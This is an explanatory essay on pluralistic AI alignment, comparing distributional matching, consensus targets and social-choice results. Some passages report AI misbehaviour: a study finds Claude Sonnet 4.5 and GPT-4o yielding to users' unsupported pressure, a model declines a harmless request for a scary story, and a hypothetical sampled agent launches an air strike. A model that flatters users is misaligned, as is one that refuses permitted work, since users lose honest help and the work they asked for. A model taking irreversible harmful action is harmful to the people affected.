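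Some changes raised accuracy and reduced inequality. When Jian and colleagues included a group's real answers to three related questions in the prompt, accuracy rose for nearly all the models. When they chose those questions by matching words, the simplest method, GLM-4-9B's inequality fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Extra training on text in a country's language was less dependable. An Arabic version of Llama 2 became 3.4% more accurate for Morocco but 1.2% less accurate for Jordan, perhaps because a single body of Arabic text covers very different societies. Adding related answers requires interviews with the same group, so it can't help with Tanzanians or anyone else the survey didn't reach.

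## What is the case for matching the distribution?

Training a model on survey percentages can bring its answers closer to a population's, though it works better for some countries than others. Even a developer who could match the percentages perfectly would need a reason to, because a chatbot that gives each answer as often as people do isn't obviously better than one that explains the disagreement and leaves the choice to the user.

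### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be *pluralistic*, meaning that it makes room for people's different values. Suppose a married woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents. In an imaginary reference population, 45% of people would tell her to go, 35% to stay, and 20% to do whatever her husband decides.

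They call the result of distributional matching *distributional pluralism*. The model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. If many women ask this question, the model tells 45% of them to go, 35% to stay and 20% to obey their husbands.

*Overton pluralism* means giving all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Developers can add restrictions, such as for safety. The model would explain the case for going and for staying. A fifth of the population is arguably a significant swath, so the model would also present obedience as an option unless a developer had ruled that out.

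*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the woman says that duty to her parents comes first, the model reasons from that priority and probably advises her to stay.

One model may be unable to provide all three forms of pluralism at once. For example, a model that always lays out every reasonable view never gives the short, one-sided answers that most people would give. Both Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues treated their comparisons with survey answers as probes, but Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers should often try to increase some form of pluralism.

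### A lottery over people

A model that matches the distribution behaves like a lottery that picks a random member of the reference population and gives that person's answer. If 45 people in 100 would say "go", the lottery picks one of them 45% of the time. In general,

$$P(\text{model answers } y) = \frac{\text{number of people who answer } y}{\text{number of people}}$$

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, this lottery is called *random dictatorship* because the person picked decides alone. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. The lottery can easily include weights. Population weighting gives everyone the same chance of being picked, and equal-country weighting picks a country first and then a person in it.

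Some models may already work roughly like this. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model that has only learned to predict text is an implicit lottery among the people who wrote that text, weighted by how much each person wrote, so someone with ten thousand forum posts counts far more than someone with ten. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified version of preference training. If the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use, its average effect on people's welfare equals that of picking a random rater for each question. Real training usually sharpens the model's choices further, as in the earlier example where a 60% majority became 98%, and the equivalence then fails.

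The lottery is proportional, meaning each answer's probability equals the share of people who put it first. Kim and colleagues require only that the probability divided by the share never fall below some positive minimum. In the lottery this ratio is always 1. Standard preference training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model fails the requirement, because it always chooses the majority's answer when there are two options, however narrow the majority.

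Surveys suit this lottery better than the pairwise comparisons that developers usually collect. A survey question with a fixed list of options records first choices directly. Pairwise comparisons can leave it unclear how many people put each answer first, so Kim and colleagues conclude that no method can recover the exact lottery from such comparisons alone.

### What Gibbard proved

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and give each option a probability of winning. He called a rule *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. One of his examples is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose the option ranked first on it. Lying can't help, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner gets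 whatever they ranked first.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of two simple kinds of rule. Under one kind, only a single person's ballot matters, and under the other, only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, the only strategy-proof rules are lotteries among dictators. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, everyone must have the same chance of being drawn. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) points out that this uniqueness depends on nobody being indifferent between options. It proves that once ties are allowed, and there are at least four people and four options, no extension of the lottery that treats people and options evenly can keep both its efficiency and its resistance to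 lying.

Resistance to lying could become important for a value target. Suppose ten people rate a statement from 1 to 10. Nine answer 5, and the tenth, Farid, thinks the right answer is 7. If the target is the average, an honest answer from Farid makes it 5.2, while answering 10 raises it to 5.5, which is closer to what he wants. Under distributional matching, the same lie makes the model answer 10 one time in ten, where it would otherwise have answered 7, so Farid does better by telling the truth. World Values Survey respondents had no reason to think about this, since nobody told them their answers might shape a chatbot. If a survey were known to set the behaviour of widely used AI systems, political parties and churches would have good reason to coach their members on how to answer.

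Gibbard didn't recommend the lottery. He judged such mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions", and he took his theorem to show how much a rule must give up to prevent manipulation. One defect is that the lottery ignores compromises. Suppose half of a population prefers A and the other half B, and everyone values their favourite at 100, the other side's favourite at 0 and a third option, C, at 80. Nobody puts C first, so the lottery never chooses it. The lottery gives everyone an expected value of 50, while C would give everyone 80. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that always avoids this kind of waste must make one fixed person the dictator.

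The lottery also doesn't account for how much people care. In the earlier Pell Grant example, always mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 3.2 points. Under the lottery, the grant would come up only 20% of the time, for an average of 0.64, and under majority rule it would never come up. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery's shortfall can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. When they estimated it from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers, they found only limited losses, because such lopsided cases didn't arise.

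### Harmful views keep their share too

The most common argument for matching the distribution is that it preserves minority views. Under ordinary training, a model might never give an answer that 49% of people hold, while under matching it would give that answer 49% of the time. Similarly, it would give an answer held by 5% of people 5% of the time.

Matching the distribution protects harmful views just as well. If a million women ask about the job abroad, the model tells 200,000 of them to obey their husbands. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers before matching the distribution.

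That repair is sensible, but the developer can do it in more than one way. They can drop the 20% who gave the unacceptable answer and rescale the rest, or keep those people and use their second choice. Suppose all of those people would say "stay" if "obey" weren't available.

| | Go | Stay | Obey your husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Drop the people who said "obey" | 56% | 44% | – |
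| Use their second choice | 45% | 55% | – |

The first method discards all of these people's answers, even on the legitimate question of whether to go or stay, and reverses which option has the majority. The second seems fairer, but most surveys don't ask for second choices.

Someone also has to decide which answers are unacceptable, and popularity is a poor guide. A view that 3% of people hold, such as that eating honey is wrong, may be harmless, while one that 20% hold may do serious harm. Setting the range of acceptable answers therefore takes a moral judgment that the response distribution doesn't supply. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies hold together by managing conflict, without their members sharing the same goals, and that trying to align an AI system with one set of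 values may mean imposing one group's values on others. This is a good argument for a wide range, but some answers still have to be excluded. Matching then protects only the minorities whose views seem reasonable to whoever sets the range.

Representing a minority also doesn't necessarily protect it, because a group that gets its way 10% of the time still has to live with other people's choices the rest of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how 2,387 participants in the Community Alignment dataset would fare under several rules. Some would do worse under the lottery than if the model chose between answers by tossing a coin. The same was true of ordinary preference training and of a rule that maximised total benefit.

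### One user sees one answer

Matching can also seem more truthful. A model that always tells people to go gives the impression that everyone agrees, when more than half of the population would have answered differently. Matching keeps the disagreement visible, but only to someone who can see thousands of answers.

The woman asking about her parents sees only one answer. If the model tells her to stay, she learns nothing about the 45% who would have told her to go. Across 1,000 conversations, a view that 10% of people hold will usually appear between 81 and 119 times, but a user who asks the same question ten times still has a 35% chance of never seeing it.

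The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, described a similar scheme for elections. Officials would draw one ballot at random in each district, and the candidate named on it would win the seat. A single district could get an odd result, but over many districts the winners would reflect the electorate well. In a parliament, those winners then meet and argue with each other. A chatbot's answers are not brought together in this way, because its users never see one another's answers.

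Truthfulness is therefore a better argument for telling users about the distribution than for drawing answers from it. The model could explain why many people would go and many would stay, and say roughly how common each view is. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving the level of support for each answer to avoid false balance, where a fringe opinion and a mainstream one are presented as equally common. The model needs to know the percentages accurately to do this, but its own answers don't have to follow them. On factual questions, drawing answers from the distribution would be plainly untruthful, because the model would repeat popular mistakes as often as people make them.

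### Influence on a very large number of users

When very many people use the same model, even a slight influence on each of them can change what a whole society thinks. Matching has a real mathematical advantage here. Let $p$ be the share of people who favour going, $q$ the share of the model's answers that favour going, and $f$ the fraction of people who adopt whatever the model tells them. Afterwards, the share who favour going is

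$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

Suppose 60% of people favour going and, in each round, 10% of people adopt the model's answer. If the model always recommends going, the share in favour rises to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64% after one round and 86% after ten. If the model matches the population, $q$ equals $p$ and the share stays at 60%. Matching is the only policy that leaves every possible distribution of opinion unchanged.

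Some people still change their minds even though the total stays the same. Of those who adopt the model's answer, 48% get one that differs from their own, so a random draw makes 4.8% of the population switch sides. Half switch in each direction, so the changes cancel out. These people could reasonably complain that the model gave them a stranger's opinion when it could have given them reasons.

The advantage also depends on recent data. If support for going has risen to 70% since the last survey and the model still matches the old 60%, it pulls opinion back to 69%. Matching answers from several years earlier would therefore slightly slow a society that is changing its mind.

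### When the user has already taken a side

Survey questions give a model no sign of what the user thinks, but real users often reveal their views. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that the model's answer to such a user matters more than its answers across all users. They are especially worried about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to.

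A sycophantic model can match the distribution perfectly. Suppose 60% of users favour going and 40% favour staying, and all of them say which they favour when they ask for advice. The table shows how often three models recommend going.

| | To users who favour going | To users who favour staying | To all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model that leans towards the user | 80% | 30% | 60% |
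| Model that always agrees | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The last column shows the *marginal* distribution, averaged over everyone, and the other two show distributions *conditional* on the user's view. An ordinary alignment score uses only the marginal distribution, so all three models would get a perfect score, even though the third never presents users with a view opposed to their own.

To see how real models behave, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations. In each one, a user asks for guidance while making a debatable claim, then insists on a stronger version without new evidence or argument. One user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and, after a warning, tells the model to just confirm the plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of the conversations. Of the cases where it changed its position, three independent coders judged that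 it had a good reason in only 18% and had simply yielded in 49%. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user in 81%. Both models held firm more often when facts could settle the question.

The test is small, both models are old, and the conversations were designed to apply pressure, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. A third of the users' claims were also broadly correct, so a model that moved towards one of those improved its answer, even if for a bad reason. But these limits don't affect the logical point in the table, which is that a close match with survey percentages can't show that a model exposes its users to disagreement.

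The lottery doesn't solve this problem either. The model contradicts some users, but only by chance, and if a user objects and the model draws again, its answer may change for no reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to point out where reasonable people disagree and to revise its position only in response to reasons.

### Acting by lottery

Advice leaves the final decision to the user, but AI systems increasingly act on their own. Suppose 5% of a population would respond to a border incident with an air strike. An agent that matched this population would have a 5% chance of launching one. If it handled twenty such incidents, the chance of at least one strike would be 64%. Being proportional over many decisions doesn't make up for one that can't be undone. Amar (1984) took lottery voting seriously but thought it workable only for choosing representatives, who would then make the policy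 decisions.

Even when little is at stake, an agent that samples a new answer each time will contradict itself. If a model says "go" with 60% probability and "stay" with 40%, it has a 91% chance of giving both answers when asked five times. An assistant may book a removal van on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday. Sorensen and colleagues say that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

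The developer could instead draw one person per user and keep to that person's values. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that drawing once gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing again for every question. But their model adds up the benefits of separate decisions, so it leaves out the welfare lost by starting one plan and finishing another. Drawing once avoids that loss. If the draw selects a real respondent with a complete set of answers, it also avoids contradictions like the one in the assisted-dying example. The procedure is fair before the draw because everyone has an equal chance of being chosen.

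The result can still be hard to accept. One in five of the women in the first example would get an assistant that permanently defers to husbands, and the rest would get some other stranger's values. Most users would presumably prefer an assistant that follows their own values, within limits, and steerable pluralism offers that without assigning values at random.

### Where matching fits

Most of these objections don't apply to simulation and forecasting. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism crucial for such uses, which include trying out survey questions and modelling how a population behaves. A simulation must include harmful opinions in realistic numbers, as with the question about wife-beating. Each draw represents one simulated person, and nobody acts on that person's opinion.

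Matching also suits some minor creative tasks. A novelist who asks for twenty villagers with opinions on a new mosque would probably want them to disagree about as much as real villagers do. Developers who want people to compare a wide range of answers could use matching to generate them, though they might include rare views more often than a strict match would.

For personal advice, the arguments from truthfulness and influence support either a reply that covers the reasonable views and says how common they are, or one that follows values the user has stated. Researchers have studied the first kind of reply, a form of Overton pluralism, much less than the second. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies of pluralistic alignment by their aim and by the group whose views they used, counting a study more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concerned distributional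 pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism.

Leibo and colleagues point out that a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service representative, so there is little reason to expect one kind of pluralism to fit every product. The hardest cases are decisions that bind many people at once, such as a general rule about what a model will refuse to do. Users can't each have their own version of such a rule, and listing their views doesn't decide what it should be. A lottery would decide, but it could never select an option like C, which everyone could have accepted but nobody ranked first.

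## What is the case for a consensus target?

For rules that bind every user, the main alternative to a lottery is a consensus target, a rule or answer that people on different sides could accept. But researchers use "consensus" in at least four senses, which can lead to different rules from the same survey data.

### Four meanings of consensus

Suppose a company needs a rule on when its chatbot may joke about religion. It asks 600 secular people and 400 devout people which of four rules they like best and which they would accept.

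| The chatbot may joke about | First choice | Secular people who accept it | Devout people who accept it | All who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No religion | 35% | 20% | 95% | 50% |
| The user's own religion, if asked | 10% | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Any religion, if asked | 25% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Any religion, unasked | 30% | 70% | 5% | 44% |

The *majority answer*, or the most popular one when there are more than two options, is a ban on all such jokes, but only half of these people would accept it.

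The *median*, with the rules ordered from strictest to loosest, is jokes about any religion, if asked, which most devout people reject.

*Agreement across groups* requires every group to find the rule acceptable. Only the second rule comes close, although it is the first choice of just 10%.

The fourth meaning is the philosopher John Rawls's *overlapping consensus*, in which people endorse the same principle for reasons drawn from their own religion or philosophy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies the idea to AI. Some people support human rights because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have reduced harm in practice. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough. A devout person might accept the second joke rule because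 believers can laugh at themselves without contempt, or only for fear of a looser rule. The percentages in the table would be the same in both cases, so this kind of survey can't distinguish an overlapping consensus from a truce.

### A compromise that nobody can rig

Farid, who wanted a rating of 7 when nine others answered 5, could pull the average towards his view by answering 10. But the median would stay at 5 whatever he answered. In general, a person whose ideal lies above the median can move it only by answering below it, which makes the result worse for them.

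In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied rules for choosing among options that lie on a line, assuming that each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Gibbard's theorem allows people to have any ranking, so Moulin's narrower assumption leaves room for rules that the theorem excludes. Moulin considered rules that use only people's favourite points, treat everyone alike, never pick a point that everybody would want to move away from, and give nobody a reason to lie. He showed that every such rule adds a fixed set of imaginary answers, one fewer than the number of people, and takes the median of the whole list.

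For example, five people say how graphic a chatbot's horror stories may be, from 1 to 10, and answer 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. The company adds four imaginary answers:

| Imaginary answers | Result | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10, 10 | 6 | The ordinary median |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | 2 | The highest level that four of the five want to reach or exceed |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Level 5, unless everyone is on the same side of it |

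A company can therefore build in caution or a default without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. But the theorem doesn't determine where to put the imaginary answers, and in this example they matter more than any single person's opinion.

Moulin's assumption also fails for some value questions. For example, a person might think a chatbot should joke about all religions or none, and like rules that allow jokes about only some religions least. The median remains unstable in a sharply divided population, like country D's in the divorce example.

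### Multiplying the groups' agreement

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, measures agreement across groups directly. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. Each statement $s$ then gets a score for *group-aware consensus*:

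$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula multiplies together the share of each group $g$ that agrees. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if there is any group in which no one agrees.

Suppose 90% of a group of 900 people back a statement, but only 10% of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 82%, but the score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 65% of both groups back scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, so it ranks far higher despite less overall support. The formula doesn't include group size, so the 100 people can block what the 900 want. This resembles equal-country weighting, with opinion groups in place of countries.

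The score depends heavily on how the software draws the groups, because a minority has a veto only if the software puts it in a group of its own. If the software had split the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500 and put all 100 dissenters in the second, support would have been 90% in the first group and 74% in the second. The score would have risen from 0.09 to 0.67 with no change in the votes.

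The number of groups matters too, because every additional factor below 1 lowers the product. If a developer treated the 66 countries and territories in wave 7 of the World Values Survey as the groups, a statement that 95% of people in each accepted would score only 0.03. Taking the 66th root of the product raises the score to 0.95, but it also nearly eliminates the veto. If support fell to 10% in one country and stayed at 95% in the other 65, the corrected score would still be 0.92. Using the lowest group's support as the score avoids both problems, but it lets one group alone determine the score.

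### Why aim for a shared rule?

Some decisions need a single answer, not a 60 to 40 split between views. A company has to decide whether its model may help someone buy a gun and what the model does when a user mentions suicide, and the people affected need to know the answer in advance. A consensus target can also allow compromises that a lottery over first choices would miss, like option C in the earlier example.

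Gabriel's main argument is that building a moral theory into AI would mean imposing it on people who reject it. This applies even to the true theory, because someone who had found it could not convince everybody else by evidence and reasoning. Letting each society follow its own principles would help only up to a point, because AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet. If people can endorse a shared principle from within their own outlook, they can live under it without giving up their beliefs.

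A consensus test also filters out views that only one group could accept. Under distributional matching, a developer had to remove the advice to obey one's husband by hand. If 40% of one group and 5% of another would accept that advice, it scores 0.02 (0.40 × 0.05) and is excluded without the developer having to judge it.

This filter fails when the people who would suffer don't form a group of their own. Suppose gay people make up 5% of each of two opinion groups, and everyone else agrees with the statement that a chatbot should refuse to discuss gay relationships. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. For this reason, Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices, even those that a society widely supports, and suggests human rights as a source. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence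 against the person, so they give little guidance on what a model should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but they have much less support worldwide.

People can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness. Some people take fairness to mean only that a system shouldn't be biased, while others also care about who gains and loses from the technology. Most of the documents came from richer countries, and companies wrote the largest share.

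### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to write principles for a language model. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had not read or talked about generative AI. Participants proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

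The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the constitution of the AI company Anthropic, which they used for comparison. This put the threshold at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass. The researchers acknowledge that this cutoff for consensus is arbitrary. A constitution with fewer ideas would have led to a higher threshold.

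The scores are also less precise than their three decimal places imply. If the votes fell evenly across the 275 statements, each got about 140, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an estimate of a true agreement rate of 85% can be off by about ten points either way, enough to move a statement across the threshold.

*Collective Constitutional AI* then compared two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

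*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is accurate within each group, where the 15% who disagree are overruled. But a statement also needed at least 72% support in the less favourable group, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller one.

The public constitution has 75 principles, but many give the model little guidance. One is to choose the response "that has the most good qualities". The constitution also leaves out two proposals that split the groups, one to put the common good ahead of individual rights and the other to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the model has no guidance on a question that divides Americans. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such principles allow many readings and give no way to decide which takes priority when they conflict. Huang and colleagues concede that they left these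 trade-offs to the model.

Even a specific principle can have unintended effects. One principle is that the model should choose the least scary response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with this principle declined, while the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The Americans who voted for the principle were probably thinking of a menacing machine rather than a user who wanted a ghost story.

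Whether a thin consensus is enough depends on what it is used for. According to earlier research summarised in *C3AI* (2025), training on a few general principles about the good of humanity makes a model relatively harmless, but steering its behaviour in finer detail takes more specific principles. Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get that detail by asking 500 Americans what mattered to them in particular situations, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". About 89% considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. This shows agreement on the procedure, which may be easier to reach than agreement on its outcome.

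### Agreement that forms during discussion

Polis looks for agreement among opinions that people already hold. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used an AI mediator to try to help people reach agreement. They named the mediator the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how free discussion can lead to agreement. All 5,734 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and most came from an online recruitment platform.

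In a typical session, five people each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The participants criticised the winning statement in private, and the system revised it and held another vote.

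Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together.

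Minorities made up 29% of the participants in divided groups on average. In an analysis of the wording, their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after the critiques, slightly more than their share. People's own opinions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The initial majority grew in about 30% of the discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

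The choice of voting rule affects how much a statement has to please the least satisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternatives. Suppose four of five people rate statement X 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 1, while statement Y gets four 5s and a 4. X has the higher average (5.8 against 4.8) and would win a vote by four to one. A rule based only on the lowest rating, in the spirit of Rawls, would choose Y. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, partly because people can distort an average by overstating how strongly they feel. It would choose X if these were the only two statements.

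Discussion also changes what the consensus is. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to represent the British population, support for making asylum policy more welcoming rose from 39% to 51%. A majority target would therefore have been against the change if built before the assembly and for it if built afterwards. The later answers were more considered, but the assembly consisted of three one-hour sessions without expert testimony. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, although they tested a limited number of discussions. Even a fair process leaves a gap between the assembly's conclusions and the reference population's views, because the rest of the population did not take part in the discussion.

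Critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. In response to this kind of worry, Tessler and colleagues say that participants may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement can guide how a chatbot presents a dispute, but it doesn't settle which rule a company should adopt.

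### A crowd from 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar study with a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They ranked four possible replies to each of a series of sensitive requests. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies using the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

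An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the rules on one question in five, or that a fifth of the people disagree with them on every question. The first pattern is much closer to consensus. The public's role was advisory. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt, weighing risks that the participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation, and did not check the final wording with the participants.

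Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same participants to test how much a consensus leaves out. People had written and rated criteria for a good reply, about 15 for each request. The full set keeps all of them, including those that contradict each other. A "core" set keeps at most four criteria that are popular and compatible. In new ratings, the core set predicted the crowd's average ranking of replies as well as the full set, ordering 76% of pairs correctly compared with 75%.

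This doesn't show that the core preserves everyone's values, because the test compares it with an average, in which minority views already count for little. Both sets predicted individual choices only a little over 60% of the time. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core requires the reply to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as others. Many people hold that view, but a religious parent who doesn't is unlikely to see it as common ground. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

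### Conditions that no rule can meet together

Perhaps a better voting rule could fix these problems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain why there is a limit to this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with at least three options, no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

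- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Reasonable methods therefore disagree, as an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters shows.

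| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count, which standard preference training resembles, gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest result, A's one-vote win over B, and B comes first. Each option is therefore the group's choice under one of the three methods.

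Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the fourth condition has to be given up, so the ranking of two answers will sometimes depend on which other answers are on the list. Developers can limit this effect with a voting rule like the Habermas Machine's, which ensures that near-copies of a statement don't change which position wins. Under that rule, a clumsily worded version of "stay" would not have made "go" lose in the earlier example.

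Standard methods for training reward models can fail even the unanimity condition, scoring one answer above another that every rater prefers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for reward models that score an answer by adding up weighted features. They also designed a rule that always satisfies the condition, so this failure, unlike the one in Arrow's theorem, is avoidable.

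Under group-aware consensus, a statement's score can change even when nobody changes their vote on it. The software draws the opinion groups from all the votes together, so adding statements about an unrelated subject can redraw the groups. The method therefore may not escape Arrow's theorem, even though participants judge each statement separately and never rank them.

### Matching, consensus or both?

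*Collective Constitutional AI* also allows a direct comparison with matching. The researchers ran both models on OpinionQA, the benchmark that compares a model's answers with American opinion polls. The model trained on the public's principles matched Americans two to three percentage points less well than the other model in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute the gap to this model declining more often to give an opinion. Americans had agreed that a chatbot should be impartial, and an impartial chatbot doesn't answer polls the way Americans do. People's own opinions differ from how they want a chatbot to behave, and a developer can't fully satisfy both.

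Matching always produces a result, because every population has a response distribution, while a consensus may not exist. In the first example, the rule allowing jokes about any religion scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If everyone who doesn't accept the rule wants such jokes forbidden, the proposal to forbid them scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Neither score is near a reasonable threshold, so whether the chatbot jokes depends on whether the company allows or forbids such things by default. The consensus method doesn't specify a default for contested questions like this one.

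Hybrid approaches use consensus only to set outer limits and allow variety within them. For the woman deciding whether to take a job abroad, a consensus test would rule out advising her to obey her husband. Within that limit, the model could follow her stated values or set out the remaining views. Gabriel describes a similar structure in which people can direct an AI system freely within a widely endorsed moral framework. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) likewise combines a commitment to customisation with fixed guardrails against serious harm.

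Conitzer and colleagues suggest another mixture, in which voting rules that elect several winners, such as those used to choose a committee, could select a few answers that together represent the voters. The model could then list them all, which would give an overview of opinion without a company's staff deciding which views to include.

In a hybrid, the hardest disagreements are about the limits, because users choose everything else for themselves. In OpenAI's study, people agreed most with the company's rules on honesty, humility and fairness, which few users would want to switch off. Their views differed from the rules mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories, where a hybrid most needs an agreed limit.

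## Should survey answers set the target at all?

Distributional matching and consensus targets both assume that if people tell an interviewer they value something, an AI system has a reason to act accordingly. Some WVS questions make this hard to accept. One asks people to rate the statement that men make better political leaders than women do, from 1 ("agree strongly") to 4 ("disagree strongly"). *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports national averages from 1.73 to 3.69. An average of 1.73 means that at least 63% of respondents agreed, because everyone who disagreed scored a 3 or a 4.

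### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose a political party in the country with the lowest average uses a model to shortlist candidates. The fact that at least 63% of people there think men lead better doesn't imply that the model should prefer male candidates. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. To make that move, the developer needs a further premise, such as "a model should treat people in the way most of the population thinks right". That premise is itself a moral claim, and in this case it leads to discrimination.

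A second survey can't establish that survey answers should set the target. If 80% of people said that AI should follow majority opinion, a developer who treated that result as binding would already be assuming that majority opinion is binding.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, finds that researchers in machine ethics often use survey data as a proxy for moral facts. They collect people's judgments about dilemmas and score an algorithm by how often its decisions match those judgments. A perfect score shows that the algorithm's decisions match average opinion, but not that they are right.

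### What an answer leaves out

The statement about leaders is also partly a factual claim. Someone may agree with it because they have heard that economies shrink under women leaders. If that is false, their answer is wrong by their own standards, and a model that matches their answer repeats the mistake.

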